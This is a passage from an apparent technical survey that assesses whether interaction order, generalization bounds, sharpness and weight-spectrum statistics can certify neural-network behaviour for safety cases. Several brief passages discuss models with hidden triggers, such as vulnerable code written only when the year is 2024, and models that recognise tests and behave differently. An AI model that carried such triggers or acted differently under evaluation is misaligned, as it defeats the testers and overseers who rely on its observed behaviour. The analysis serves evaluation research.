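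The experiments used simple networks trained on census records and television news data, and three image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. The similarity generally fell as the interaction order rose. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in four image classifiers, including ones trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of birds.

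The formula may explain part of this fall. An effect of order k combines 2^k outputs by adding and subtracting them, so small irregularities build up. Chen and colleagues proved that if each output contains independent noise with variance σ², the effect has variance 2^k σ². The noise in an order-10 effect therefore has about 23 times the standard deviation of the noise in an order-1 effect. High-order averages would then match less well even if the network used simple and complex patterns equally reliably.

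Experiments with wrong labels provide better evidence. Zhou and colleagues trained three types of image classifier on digits and on CIFAR-10, with 0% to 30% of the labels wrong. Networks trained with more wrong labels usually had stronger high-order interactions. In the two-phase study, Zhang and colleagues mislabelled only 0.17% of the training examples, then compared 100 of these with 100 ordinary ones. The networks used interactions of much higher order for the mislabelled examples. A network has to memorise such examples, so this result links at least one kind of memorisation to high-order interactions, but it does not show that every complex interaction is memorised.

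He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a similar criticism from within the group in *Towards the Three-Phase Dynamics of Generalization Power of a DNN*. They judged that the experiments with wrong labels and those on robustness to input noise were not rigorous enough to establish the rule, and that a proper test had to check whether each individual interaction generalizes.

### Interactions during training

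In the two-phase study, Zhang and colleagues followed seven types of network on six datasets of images, text and 3D shapes. Before training, most of the interaction strength was at medium orders. Random effects would produce this pattern because there are more medium-sized sets. For example, ten parts can form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. Early training removed medium- and high-order interactions and strengthened low-order ones. Later, the networks learned interactions of gradually increasing order, and the gap between test loss and training loss widened.

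The researchers placed the boundary between the two phases at the epoch where the gap began to widen, so the match in timing is weaker evidence than it appears. Still, most of the networks had mainly low-order interactions just before that point and acquired more complex ones afterwards. Test accuracy also kept rising in the second phase, so a developer who stopped training as soon as the order began to increase could end up with a less accurate model.

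Cheng and colleagues tried to estimate, without comparing training and test data, how much of a network's interaction strength generalises. They hypothesised that generalising interactions are strongest at low orders and decline at higher ones, while non-generalising interactions peak at medium orders. They fitted a combination of these two curves to a network's interactions to estimate the size of each component. When they added noise to a network's weights or adversarial changes to its inputs, the medium-order component grew and the low-order component barely changed.

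That test mainly shows that the method can detect noise, since random effects peak at medium orders anyway. The more relevant result is that the interactions the networks gained while overfitting also peaked at medium orders, although the researchers had mislabelled 1–5% of the training examples in some datasets to make overfitting more visible. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method describes an overall trend and cannot determine whether a particular interaction generalizes.

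He et al. trained a second network on the test set and counted each interaction in the original network as generalizing if the second network also used it strongly and in the same direction. They tested image classifiers and language models that judged the sentiment of film reviews. Low-order interactions generalized better in most cases. The share of interactions that generalized rose early in training, then fell as the networks learned more complex ones. In a third phase, the networks learned almost only high-order interactions, and training loss kept falling while test loss stayed level or rose.

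He and colleagues then removed the non-generalizing interactions from the networks' outputs. Training loss rose while test loss hardly changed, so the gap between them shrank, and they concluded that these interactions directly cause overfitting. Part of this result probably follows from the criterion for removing interactions. The second network had learned the correct answers to the test examples, so filtering by it would tend to remove effects that push those examples towards wrong answers. It had not been trained on the original training examples, so the filter would also tend to remove what the first network had memorised about them. The gap would probably shrink even if interaction order had nothing to do with overfitting.

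The size of the tested models is also unclear. The paper, an unfinished draft, lists experiments on language models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, but He and colleagues write in the conclusion that they have not evaluated any above 1 billion.

The studies use "generalizing" in different senses:

| Study | What counts as generalizing | What the researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues (two-phase study) | Interactions of a given order have similar average effects on training and test data | Test data |
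| Chen and colleagues | Another network trained for the same task uses the interaction on the same input | A second model |
| Cheng and colleagues | The interaction strength fits a curve that declines with order | An assumption about the shape of both curves |
| He and colleagues | A network trained on the test data uses the interaction in the same direction | Test data and a second model |

The criteria that require labelled test data cannot make up for a shortage of good tests, because a developer who has that data can measure test error directly. These criteria may still help explain why a model fails. Comparing two models does not need labelled test data, but networks trained on similar data can learn the same shortcut. Both would then use the same interaction and fail on the same unusual inputs.

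### Unreliable decisions on individual inputs

The other internal statistics give one score for a whole model or layer, while interaction order can also give a score for a single decision. This could help find the rare bad decisions that matter most in a safety case. In the two-phase study, Zhang and colleagues argue that even a confident answer can be unreliable if it depends on many complex interactions, or on positive and negative effects that largely cancel out.

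In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used this to identify what they call confusing samples, which are inputs whose interactions have a high average order, weighted by strength. For example, an input with a total strength of 6 at order 1, 3 at order 2 and 1 at order 8 has an average order of (6 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 8)/10 = 2.

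Many confusing samples were also hard samples, meaning those with the highest loss, but the score contains information that the loss does not. Some hard samples had few interactions of any kind, so the network was uncertain because it had little basis for classifying them. The network classified some confusing samples confidently because many simple interactions outweighed the complex ones.

Networks with similar accuracy had very different sets of confusing samples, even when they had the same design and training data and differed only in their starting weights. A further experiment makes it less likely that these differences arose because the score is mostly noise. When two networks shared the weights of their first layer, they had similar confusing samples, even though the researchers had trained the remaining layers on different sets of 1,000 images.

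If the score measures something real, an auditor would have to compute it separately for every model, because a list of risky inputs for one model would not apply to another. To be useful, the score would also have to identify mistakes that the model's confidence does not reveal. Zhang and colleagues focused on what determines which samples are confusing, and their main experiments do not test whether the networks get these samples wrong more often than other samples with equally confident predictions.

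### Is lower order better?

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the effect of order more directly by training networks to favour low or high orders. They defined order differently, as the number of other parts of the image that are visible when measuring how much the presence of one part changes the contribution of another. A low-order network relies on pairs of parts that work together when little else is visible, while a high-order network relies on pairs that work together only when most of the image is visible.

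The low-order networks were trained with a penalty for relying on high-order interactions, and the high-order networks with a penalty for relying on low-order ones. Each cell in the table gives the training loss plus the gap between test and training loss, which add up to the test loss.

| Network and dataset | Low-order | Ordinary | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.093 + 0.384 | 0.004 + 0.580 | 0.004 + 0.761 |
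| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.059 + 0.396 | 0.002 + 0.507 | 0.002 + 0.614 |
| AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.188 + 1.66 | 0.016 + 2.76 | 0.027 + 2.88 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.226 + 1.75 | 0.006 + 2.98 | 0.011 + 3.35 |

The low-order networks have the smallest gap and the lowest test loss in every row, but they also fitted their training data less closely, and almost any network that does so has a smaller gap. The ordinary and high-order networks on CIFAR-10 allow a fairer comparison because their training losses are equal to three decimal places. The high-order networks have larger gaps there, which supports the rule that complex interactions generalize less well.

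The differences in accuracy were much smaller. On tabular data, Deng and colleagues call the final test accuracies of all the variants "surprisingly close". Test loss can differ even when accuracy does not, because it penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Deng and colleagues conclude that low-order interactions improve generalisation but limit how well a network can fit its data, and that these effects roughly cancel out in test accuracy.

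Low-order networks had a clearer advantage under attack. When Deng and colleagues altered census records to mislead the networks, a five-layer low-order network classified 42.4% correctly, compared with 38.2% for an ordinary network and 7.3% for a high-order one. On a second dataset, the figures were 29.8%, 27.0% and 22.0%. Resistance to attack matters to many safety cases, so this is some of the most relevant evidence for interaction order, but it comes from small networks. Attacking the finished model directly would have provided the same information.

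High-order networks were better at using an object's overall shape. They were much more accurate when the researchers masked only the edges of an image than when they masked it at random, which breaks up the shape. Low-order networks did no worse with random masking than with edge masking. A task that depends on the arrangement of many parts may therefore need the interactions that the rule treats as a bad sign.

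Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to respond only when a chosen set of inputs, out of ten, was present. When the set was large, the network first learned a mixture of simpler, lower-order interactions and removed them later in training. Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign that complex interactions are hard to learn and easy to get wrong. But the complex interaction was the correct one in this task, so an auditor who preferred lower-order interactions would have favoured the earlier version of the network, which was still making mistakes.

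An unsafe rule can have a lower interaction order than a safe one. Suppose an AI agent should pay an invoice only if the supplier is on an approved list, the amount matches the order and a manager has signed. Following this rule requires an interaction between at least three parts of the input. An agent that pays whenever it sees the word "urgent" uses an interaction of order 1 and is far more dangerous. A hidden trigger can also have order 1, so low order is not evidence that a model has no hidden trigger.

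### A structured way of querying the model

Researchers calculate interactions from a network's outputs on chosen inputs, so the method is a structured form of querying. In some of the image experiments, they masked patches in the activations of an early layer rather than in the image, which requires access to the model's internals, but they still calculated the effects from the final output.

Computing every effect for an input with n parts takes 2ⁿ runs, which is 1,024 for ten parts and more than a million for 20. Cheng and colleagues used ten parts per input and 50 test inputs per network, and report 35–40 seconds of computing per input. This is practical for a small network, but ten parts cover very little of a long prompt. The researchers divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid and chose ten patches at random from the central area. For text, they chose ten meaningful words. The parts they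 did not choose stayed visible throughout, so the analysis could not isolate their influence.

The results also depend on what replaces a masked part. Zhou and colleagues used the average value of each input, while Cheng and colleagues used zeros in an early layer for images and a special mask token for text. Replacing a part is never quite the same as removing it, because the network may process a grey patch as a feature of the image. In the earlier example with parts a and b, if a different replacement for b raised v(a) from 1 to 2, I(a) would be 2 and I(ab) would fall from 3 to 2. The effects would still add up to 5, so reproducing the output does not show which replacement is right. Two laboratories would have to agree on the masking value, the parts and the method of separating AND from OR interactions before they could compare results.

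Heavily masked prompts also look unnatural, so an evaluation-aware model might recognise them as a test. Interaction order is therefore better suited to adding detail to behavioural tests than to replacing them.

Masking only removes parts of an input, which is the method's main weakness for finding hidden behaviour. The model in the earlier example wrote vulnerable code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. If an auditor starts with a 2023 prompt, every masked version contains either 2023 or no year, so no run includes the trigger. If the auditor already has a 2024 prompt and chooses the year as one of the parts to mask, the analysis could show that the year contributes to the vulnerable code, but an ordinary test with the same prompt would already have exposed the behaviour.

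## What can be proved from weights and training data

The statistics in the previous sections are at best correlated with how well a model does on new data. A generalization bound is a theorem that sets an upper limit on a model's error, using only the trained model, its training data and sometimes a description of the training algorithm. This is closer to what a safety case needs, because the limit applies to a particular model rather than to how a group of models rank.

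### How a bound works

Most bounds have the same general form:

error on new data ≤ training error + complexity term

The complexity term is larger when training could have produced more possible models, and it shrinks as the number of training examples grows. The inequality holds with a stated probability, often 95%, over the random draw of those examples. A bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. In a task with ten equally common classes, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so an upper bound of 95% on the error rate is true but not useful.

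The simplest useful bounds use compression. Suppose someone chooses a model before seeing any data, then tests it on n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its observed error is more than t below its true error is at most e^(−2nt²). This reasoning doesn't apply directly to a trained model, because training searches through a huge number of candidates and keeps one that fits the data, and some candidates fit by luck. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, at least one will probably get all ten right.

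A compression bound corrects for the search by dividing the permitted failure probability, δ, among the candidates. Before seeing the data, researchers fix a code that turns strings of bits into models. A model with a code of L bits gets a share of δ × 2^(−L). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives the complexity term:

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

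With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the complexity term in the bound is about 5.9 percentage points for a model that fits into 1,000 bits. A model this compressible that fits its training data well must also do well on new data from the same source. For a model that needs a million bits, the term is 186 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. A model that nobody has managed to compress may still be very accurate.

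PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") generalises this idea. Researchers choose a prior, which is a probability distribution over models, before seeing the data. Training then produces a second distribution over models, and the penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how far training has moved from the prior. If training produces a single model with prior probability P, the divergence is ln(1/P). When P = 2^(−L), this equals L ln 2, the term in the formula above.

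### Why no bound is tight for every model

A bound can be valid and still far above the true error. *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2024) proves that in the overparameterized setting, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned model can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every training algorithm and every source of data. The paper defines the overparameterized setting as one where the training set is too small for any algorithm to learn every pattern that the models could represent.

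An example with 1,000 images and two possible labels shows why. Suppose the models can represent every possible labelling of the images, and the training set contains 500 of them. Training produces a model that labels all 500 correctly. There are two ways this could have come about:

- The algorithm happened to pick the model that is also right about the other 500 images, so the true error over all 1,000 is zero.
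- The algorithm picked arbitrarily among the models that fit. It is then right about half of the other 500, and the true error is about 25%.

The training set and the model can be identical whether the true value is 0% or 25%, so any number computed from them is the same in both cases. A valid upper bound must therefore be at least 25%, which is 25 points too high when the true value is 0%. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 12.5%, which is off by 12.5 points in either case.

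The general theorem gives the same figure, about an eighth. It uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. If the size of the training set is at most half the VC dimension, every estimate is off by at least about an eighth in some cases. These cases are not rare, because an estimate that is accurate in at least half of the lucky cases must fail in about half of the others.

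Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem covers many of the measures that did badly in the large comparisons, including ones based on weight norms and sharpness, but they acknowledge that other researchers may disagree. One objection is that the example allows any relationship between images and labels, while real labels follow patterns. Another is that large language models may not be overparameterized in the relevant sense, because developers often train them on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, although the parameters still far outnumber separate documents.

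The theorem also allows bounds that are tight for particular combinations of data and algorithm. Compression bounds, for example, can be low when the data follow a pattern that a short code can capture, and high or vacuous otherwise. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound state which data or algorithms it is meant for. A safety case that relied on such a bound would need evidence that the model met those conditions.

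### Bounds that use the training algorithm

Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns certain patterns well, no bound for it can be tight across all sources of data, even if the bound takes into account how the algorithm chooses among the models that fit the training data.

Their main example uses parity rules, where the answer depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Suppose the training data has two three-bit inputs, 100 with the answer 1 and 010 with the answer 0. The first position must count and the second must not, but the third may or may not. Two rules therefore fit the data, and they give different answers whenever the third bit is 1, which is half of all inputs.

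An algorithm that ignores the third bit unless the data require it will choose the simpler rule. Its error is zero if that rule is correct and 50% if it is not. The algorithm, the training set and the resulting model are the same in both cases, so even a complete description of the algorithm cannot determine which error rate applies. The preference for the simpler rule lets the algorithm learn it from two examples, but also makes it impossible to verify from those examples that the rule is correct.

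Gastpar and colleagues showed that when an algorithm has this kind of preference and fewer examples than input positions, no estimate is guaranteed to come within 25 percentage points of the true error more than 86% of the time. With 11 possible answers instead of two, no estimate is guaranteed to come within about 45 points more than 60% of the time. Choosing between the two possible errors by coin toss would come that close 50% of the time. Parity rules are artificial, but some neural networks can learn them with ordinary training methods.

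A later paper by the same group, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), proved that an algorithm does have a tight bound if it is sufficiently loss-stable, meaning that its error on new data barely changes when someone removes several training examples and trains again. Intuitively, a developer could train a stable algorithm on 9,000 of 10,000 examples, measure the model's error on the remaining 1,000, and expect nearly the same error from a model trained on all 10,000.

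Stability makes a model's error predictable, but the error can still be high. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs the same model is perfectly stable, however bad that model is. The 2025 paper also relates tight bounds to how much an algorithm's error can vary once the training set is known. In the parity example, the error could be zero or 50%, so no tight bound exists. Gastpar and colleagues list as an open question whether any single quantity is both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound.

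To use the positive result in a safety case, a developer would have to show that the training process is stable. Checking this directly means retraining the model several times, which developers can rarely afford for the largest models.

### Bounds for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2023) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models by training models in a form that compresses extremely well. They bounded the average loss, in bits, when predicting the next token of a new document. A loss of b bits corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of 2^(−b). The proof requires the loss to have an upper limit, so they mixed each prediction with a small amount of random guessing to give it one.

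Their bound for a model with 124 million parameters was 12.12 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 4,500. Random guessing would give 15.62 bits, or about one in 50,000. Getting this bound required a compressible model that performed much worse. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for a model trained normally, and its writing was often ungrammatical. The bound for the normal model was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous because it is higher than the figure for random guessing.

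*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counted individual tokens, instead of whole documents, as data points. This increased n enough to give useful bounds for ordinary published models stored at about two bits per weight. The table combines results from the two papers. Next-token error is how often the model's top choice for the next token is wrong.

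| Model | Unit of data | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Loss from random guessing | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124 million parameters, trained for compression | Documents | 12.12 | 15.62 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2 design, 849 million, trained for compression | Documents | 12.01 | 15.62 | 96.5% |
| Published GPT-2, 124 million | Tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
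| LLaMA2, 13 billion | Tokens | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

The largest of the three LLaMA2 models has the weakest guarantee, even though it predicts text best. With 1.2 trillion tokens and two bits per weight, the compression formula gives a penalty of about 6 percentage points on next-token error for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter model.

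The token-level bounds also guarantee less than the document-level ones. If each passage in the sampled text were cut off at some point and a new next token drawn from the process that produced the text, the bound would limit the model's average loss on those new tokens. It does not cover new passages. Lotfi and colleagues found that an estimate of this loss correlated at about 0.98 with accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes, but almost any other measure that improves steadily with size would show a similar correlation.

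Later work reduced the penalty for larger models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studied Pythia models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. In its worked example, with three bits per weight, the training loss is about 2.9 bits per token and the gap is guaranteed to be at most about 2.6 bits, so the total is well below the vacuous level of almost 16 bits. The bounds improved as the models grew, although the researchers had to leave out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it did not compress properly. This work also bounds only the token-level gap, and Finzi and colleagues note that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more than its loss on natural text.

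*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a much shorter code, which records how to repeat a model's training instead of storing its weights. A "student" model generates candidate training examples, and a "teacher" model trained on real data selects which ones the student learns from. The code stores only these selections, which take few bits when the two models nearly agree. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes roughly one bit per parameter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, reducing the code from four bits per parameter to one would cut the largest term of the bound from about 2.2 bits per token to 0.5. The resulting bounds are the tightest so far for billion-parameter models trained in this way, and they improve with size. However, they apply to the student, so a developer who wanted the guarantee would have to release the student instead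 of the teacher.

### Bounds on task accuracy and safety judgments

Two papers from 2026 prove bounds on quantities closer to those in a safety case. Both take an existing model as given and compress only the changes made by further training, so the original model's size adds nothing to the penalty in the bounds.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to models trained by trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check. They bounded average accuracy on new problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. To make the update compressible, they transferred what a larger update had learned into a tiny one, which kept 84–97% of the larger update's performance.

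In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) studied judges, which are models that decide whether another model's response is safe. They adapted five judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, to four datasets. The smallest update for an 8-billion-parameter judge took 80 bits. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter judge, whose true error rate is below the bound with 95% confidence.

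| Dataset | Training examples | Error on test data | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 20.4% | 39.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 16.4% | 29.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 28.7% | 31.6% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 21.3% | 22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the bounds for the five judges ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. A standard fine-tuning method gave vacuous bounds on every dataset but produced somewhat better judges, whose test error on BeaverTails was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower. A developer may therefore have to accept a slightly worse judge to get a guarantee.

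These bounds come closer to a safety property than the others, but they still concern average error, which counts missing a harmful response the same as flagging a harmless one. If 1% of responses were harmful, a judge that approved everything would have an error rate of 1%. A safety case would need a separate bound on the share of harmful responses that the judge misses.

The guarantee also requires the original model to be independent of the examples used to compute the bound. If the original model was trained on those examples, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Independence is hard to check for a published model whose training data are unknown.

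### Comparison with a held-out test

A held-out test gives a statistical guarantee much more simply. The model is fixed before anyone looks at the test examples, so there is no search to correct for and no complexity term. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with 95% confidence:

|measured error − true error| ≤ √[ln(40) / 2n]

With 10,000 independent examples, the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so the guarantee is the same for a model with a thousand weights as for one with a trillion. For the compression formula to give a complexity term as low as 5 percentage points from 10,000 training examples, the model would have to fit into about 68 bits, which is less than nine characters of ordinary text.

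The guarantee is stronger when failures are rare. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 independent trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most about 0.03%. By the same rule, showing that the rate is at most one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

This guarantee requires that the test examples not be used for training or model selection. If a developer uses the same 10,000 examples to choose among 1,000 finished models, the margin grows from 1.4 to about 2.3 points, because any of the 1,000 could have done well by luck. If the developer keeps changing the model in response to the test results, even the larger margin is not enough.

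A compression bound's main practical advantage is that it does not use up labelled data. Lamb and colleagues compared their bounds with held-out tests that used different shares of the same datasets. When the held-out share was very small, the compression bound was tighter, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. Held-out tests matched it once they used about 10% of the data on the two smallest datasets and 1% on Aegis. A developer with only a few hundred labelled examples might therefore benefit from a compression bound, but for one who can collect thousands of new examples, a held-out test is usually simpler and stronger.

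Bounds also have a scientific purpose that tests do not. Gastpar and colleagues point out that a held-out test measures how well a model performs without explaining why, whereas a good bound could predict how an algorithm will behave in new conditions. For a safety case about one finished model, however, measuring performance is usually more useful than explaining it. In the parity example, no calculation from the training set could identify the correct rule, but testing on ten random new examples would expose the wrong one with a probability of about 99.9%.

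### Changes in the inputs or the model's behaviour

Both kinds of guarantee assume that the sample represents the inputs the model will receive in use. Lamb and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover changes to the prompts, the system instructions or the model being judged. Zhu and colleagues can extend theirs to a new source of problems, but only with an independent labelled sample from that source. The compression penalty then disappears, and the result is an ordinary held-out test.

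A small change in the inputs can invalidate a strong test result. Suppose a model passes all 10,000 trials, but 1% of the inputs in use are of a kind that the trials did not include. If the model always fails on those inputs, its overall failure rate is at least 1%, more than 30 times the limit of 0.03%.

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test creates the same problem. Even if the questions are identical to those in use, the full input must differ in some way that reveals the test. Compression bounds do not avoid this, because their first term is the model's error on sample inputs, which is also a measurement of behaviour. A model could behave well on those inputs for the same reason that it behaves well on a held-out test.

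The complexity term does not rule out hidden behaviour either, because a harmful rule can be very short. Adding 1,000 bits to the code for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model would raise its bound on next-token error by less than a millionth of a percentage point. An 80-bit update to a safety judge leaves much less room for a new hidden rule, but the 80 bits exclude the original model, which may already contain such a rule.

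## Models built to separate the statistic from the behaviour

An internal statistic can correlate with a model's behaviour without being tied to it. Researchers can test for this with a reparametrisation, which changes a model's weights but leaves its outputs exactly or nearly the same. If the statistic changes a lot while the outputs barely change, it partly reflects how the weights encode the model rather than what the model does.

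### Rescaling two layers

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues applied this test to sharpness in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). They used networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing the weights out of it by 10 cancels the effect.

A network with two weights is enough to show the consequence. Let f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), with one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, and half the squared error as the loss. For positive w₁, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², so every pair of weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly. At any of these minima, the Hessian is:

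| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | w₂² | 1 |
| w₂ | 1 | w₁² |

The largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, a measure of sharpness, is w₁² + w₂². It is 2 at weights (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Both networks return x for every positive input and 0 for every negative one, so no behavioural test could tell them apart, even though the second is about fifty times as sharp as the first.

Dinh and colleagues proved that the same rescaling works on any ReLU network with one hidden layer. If a minimum has any curvature, there is an equivalent network whose largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, they could raise many eigenvalues at once. Rescaling also distorts worst-case sharpness as Keskar and colleagues measured it. At weights (1, 1), the changes allowed in their experiments raise the toy network's loss by less than 0.00001. At (0.001, 1000), the same rule allows w₁ to fall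 to zero, which makes the output zero and raises the loss by 0.5. The one version that Dinh and colleagues could not distort searches for the worst change only within a random subset of directions.

Rescaling layers can make a flat minimum sharp, but *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) points out that it cannot make every sharp minimum flat, because it leaves the ratios between curvatures within a layer unchanged. In the toy network, w₁² + w₂² cannot fall below 2 while the product of the weights is 1. This would limit a developer who wanted to make a poor network look flat, but not if the network included normalisation. Dinh and colleagues consider weight normalisation, which stores the direction of a set of weights separately from its size. The vector that stores the direction can have any length without affecting the output,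 and making it ten times longer divides the curvature with respect to it by 100.

### Sharpness measures that ignore rescaling

Researchers responded by designing measures that do not change when the weights are rescaled. The best known is adaptive sharpness, which scales the permitted change in each weight to that weight's size. To compute it, Cheng and colleagues multiply each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights it refers to. In the toy network, all four entries become 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both points.

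*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that several other measures of the time stayed the same when whole layers were rescaled but changed when single units were. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) explains that rescaling each hidden unit by its own factor also leaves the function exactly unchanged. Adaptive sharpness is unchanged by this rescaling too, because it treats every weight separately.

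Transformers are harder because, according to work cited in *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), their weights allow more kinds of function-preserving change than rescaling. In its basic form, an attention layer compares words using the product of two weight matrices, so a developer can multiply one by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse without changing the product. This mixes weights together, and adaptive sharpness does not cancel it. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) offers a more general measure, based on how much a change in the weights alters the model's predictions. In the toy network, for example, moving the output from 1 to 1.1 raises the loss by 0.005, whichever pair of weights produced the original output.

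A measure can be invariant under rescaling and still be uninformative, as the number of layers in a network is. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Rényi sharpness, call invariance necessary but not sufficient. Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly used adaptive sharpness, which is invariant, and still found little relation to test error in newer models. Rescaling therefore cannot be the main reason that sharpness failed in their experiments.

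### Which spectral statistics survive

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) applied the argument to weight spectra in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. If a developer multiplies one layer's weights by b and divides the next layer's by b, the first layer's eigenvalues are multiplied by b² and the second layer's are divided by b². According to their theorem, this rescaling can move every norm-based spectral statistic of a layer, including weighted α, above or below any chosen value. Plain α, the exponent fitted to the tail of the spectrum, doesn't change because it depends only on ratios between eigenvalues.

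Averaging over the layers solves the problem for some statistics, contrary to what Mason-Williams and colleagues claim. The survey of public models by Martin and colleagues averaged the logarithms of norms, and in such an average the two factors cancel because one layer gains exactly what the other loses. Weighted α still changes, because it multiplies each logarithm by that layer's α. If the two layers have α values of 4 and 3 and b is 10, the first layer's score rises by 8 and the second's falls by 6, so the average rises by 1.

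Plain α also has a weakness that the theorem does not cover. In a ReLU network, rescaling the weights can change α without changing the output. If a layer has two units with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), both eigenvalues are 1. Tripling the first unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by three changes the eigenvalues to 9 and 1 without affecting the output. When the units' incoming weight vectors are all perpendicular, the eigenvalues are their squared lengths, so a developer could choose scaling factors that give the layer any α. This would also change the next layer's spectrum, so controlling α in every layer at once would take more work. The free-energy score of Wilson and colleagues, which also depends on the shape of a spectrum, is not invariant to this rescaling either.

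### Resetting one layer at a time

Mason-Williams and colleagues changed α in a different way, based on an earlier finding that some layers of a trained network can lose everything they learned with little effect on accuracy. They trained 100 networks with five hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits. Average accuracy was 96.8%, and the average α of each layer was between 3.8 and 4.8, within the theory's healthy range of 2 to 6. They then replaced the weights of one layer at a time, either with their values from before training or with new random values from the same distribution.

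The table shows the results. The correlations between α and accuracy pool the two kinds of replacement and come from a workshop version of the study, *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2025).

| Layer | Accuracy lost with starting values (points) | Predictions unchanged with starting values | Accuracy lost with fresh values (points) | Spearman's ρ, α and accuracy |
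|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 57.4% | 86.9 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 91.7% | 86.7 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 96.2% | 86.6 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 96.8% | 87.4 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 96.3% | 87.0 | −0.21 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 91.0% | 86.8 | 0.13 |

Resetting layer 3 to its starting values lowers accuracy by 1.9 points, while resetting layer 1 lowers it by 39.9. The α values after the two resets scatter over much the same wide range, mostly above 6, so they cannot be used to tell which reset caused the larger drop.

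A statistic computed from a single layer's spectrum could hardly tell starting values from fresh ones, because both are random draws from the same distribution and their spectra look alike. The result is therefore less of a discovery than it first appears, but also more general, because no refinement of α would help. The difference lies in how the layer fits the rest of the network, which trained alongside the starting values. When Mason-Williams and colleagues gave the fresh weights the signs of the starting weights, accuracy partly recovered.

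Statistics that used data did better. One was the share of test inputs on which a layer's units switched on or off differently than before the network was damaged. Its average correlation with accuracy was −0.78. Computing it requires test data and the undamaged network, and an assessor with only a finished model doesn't have the undamaged network.

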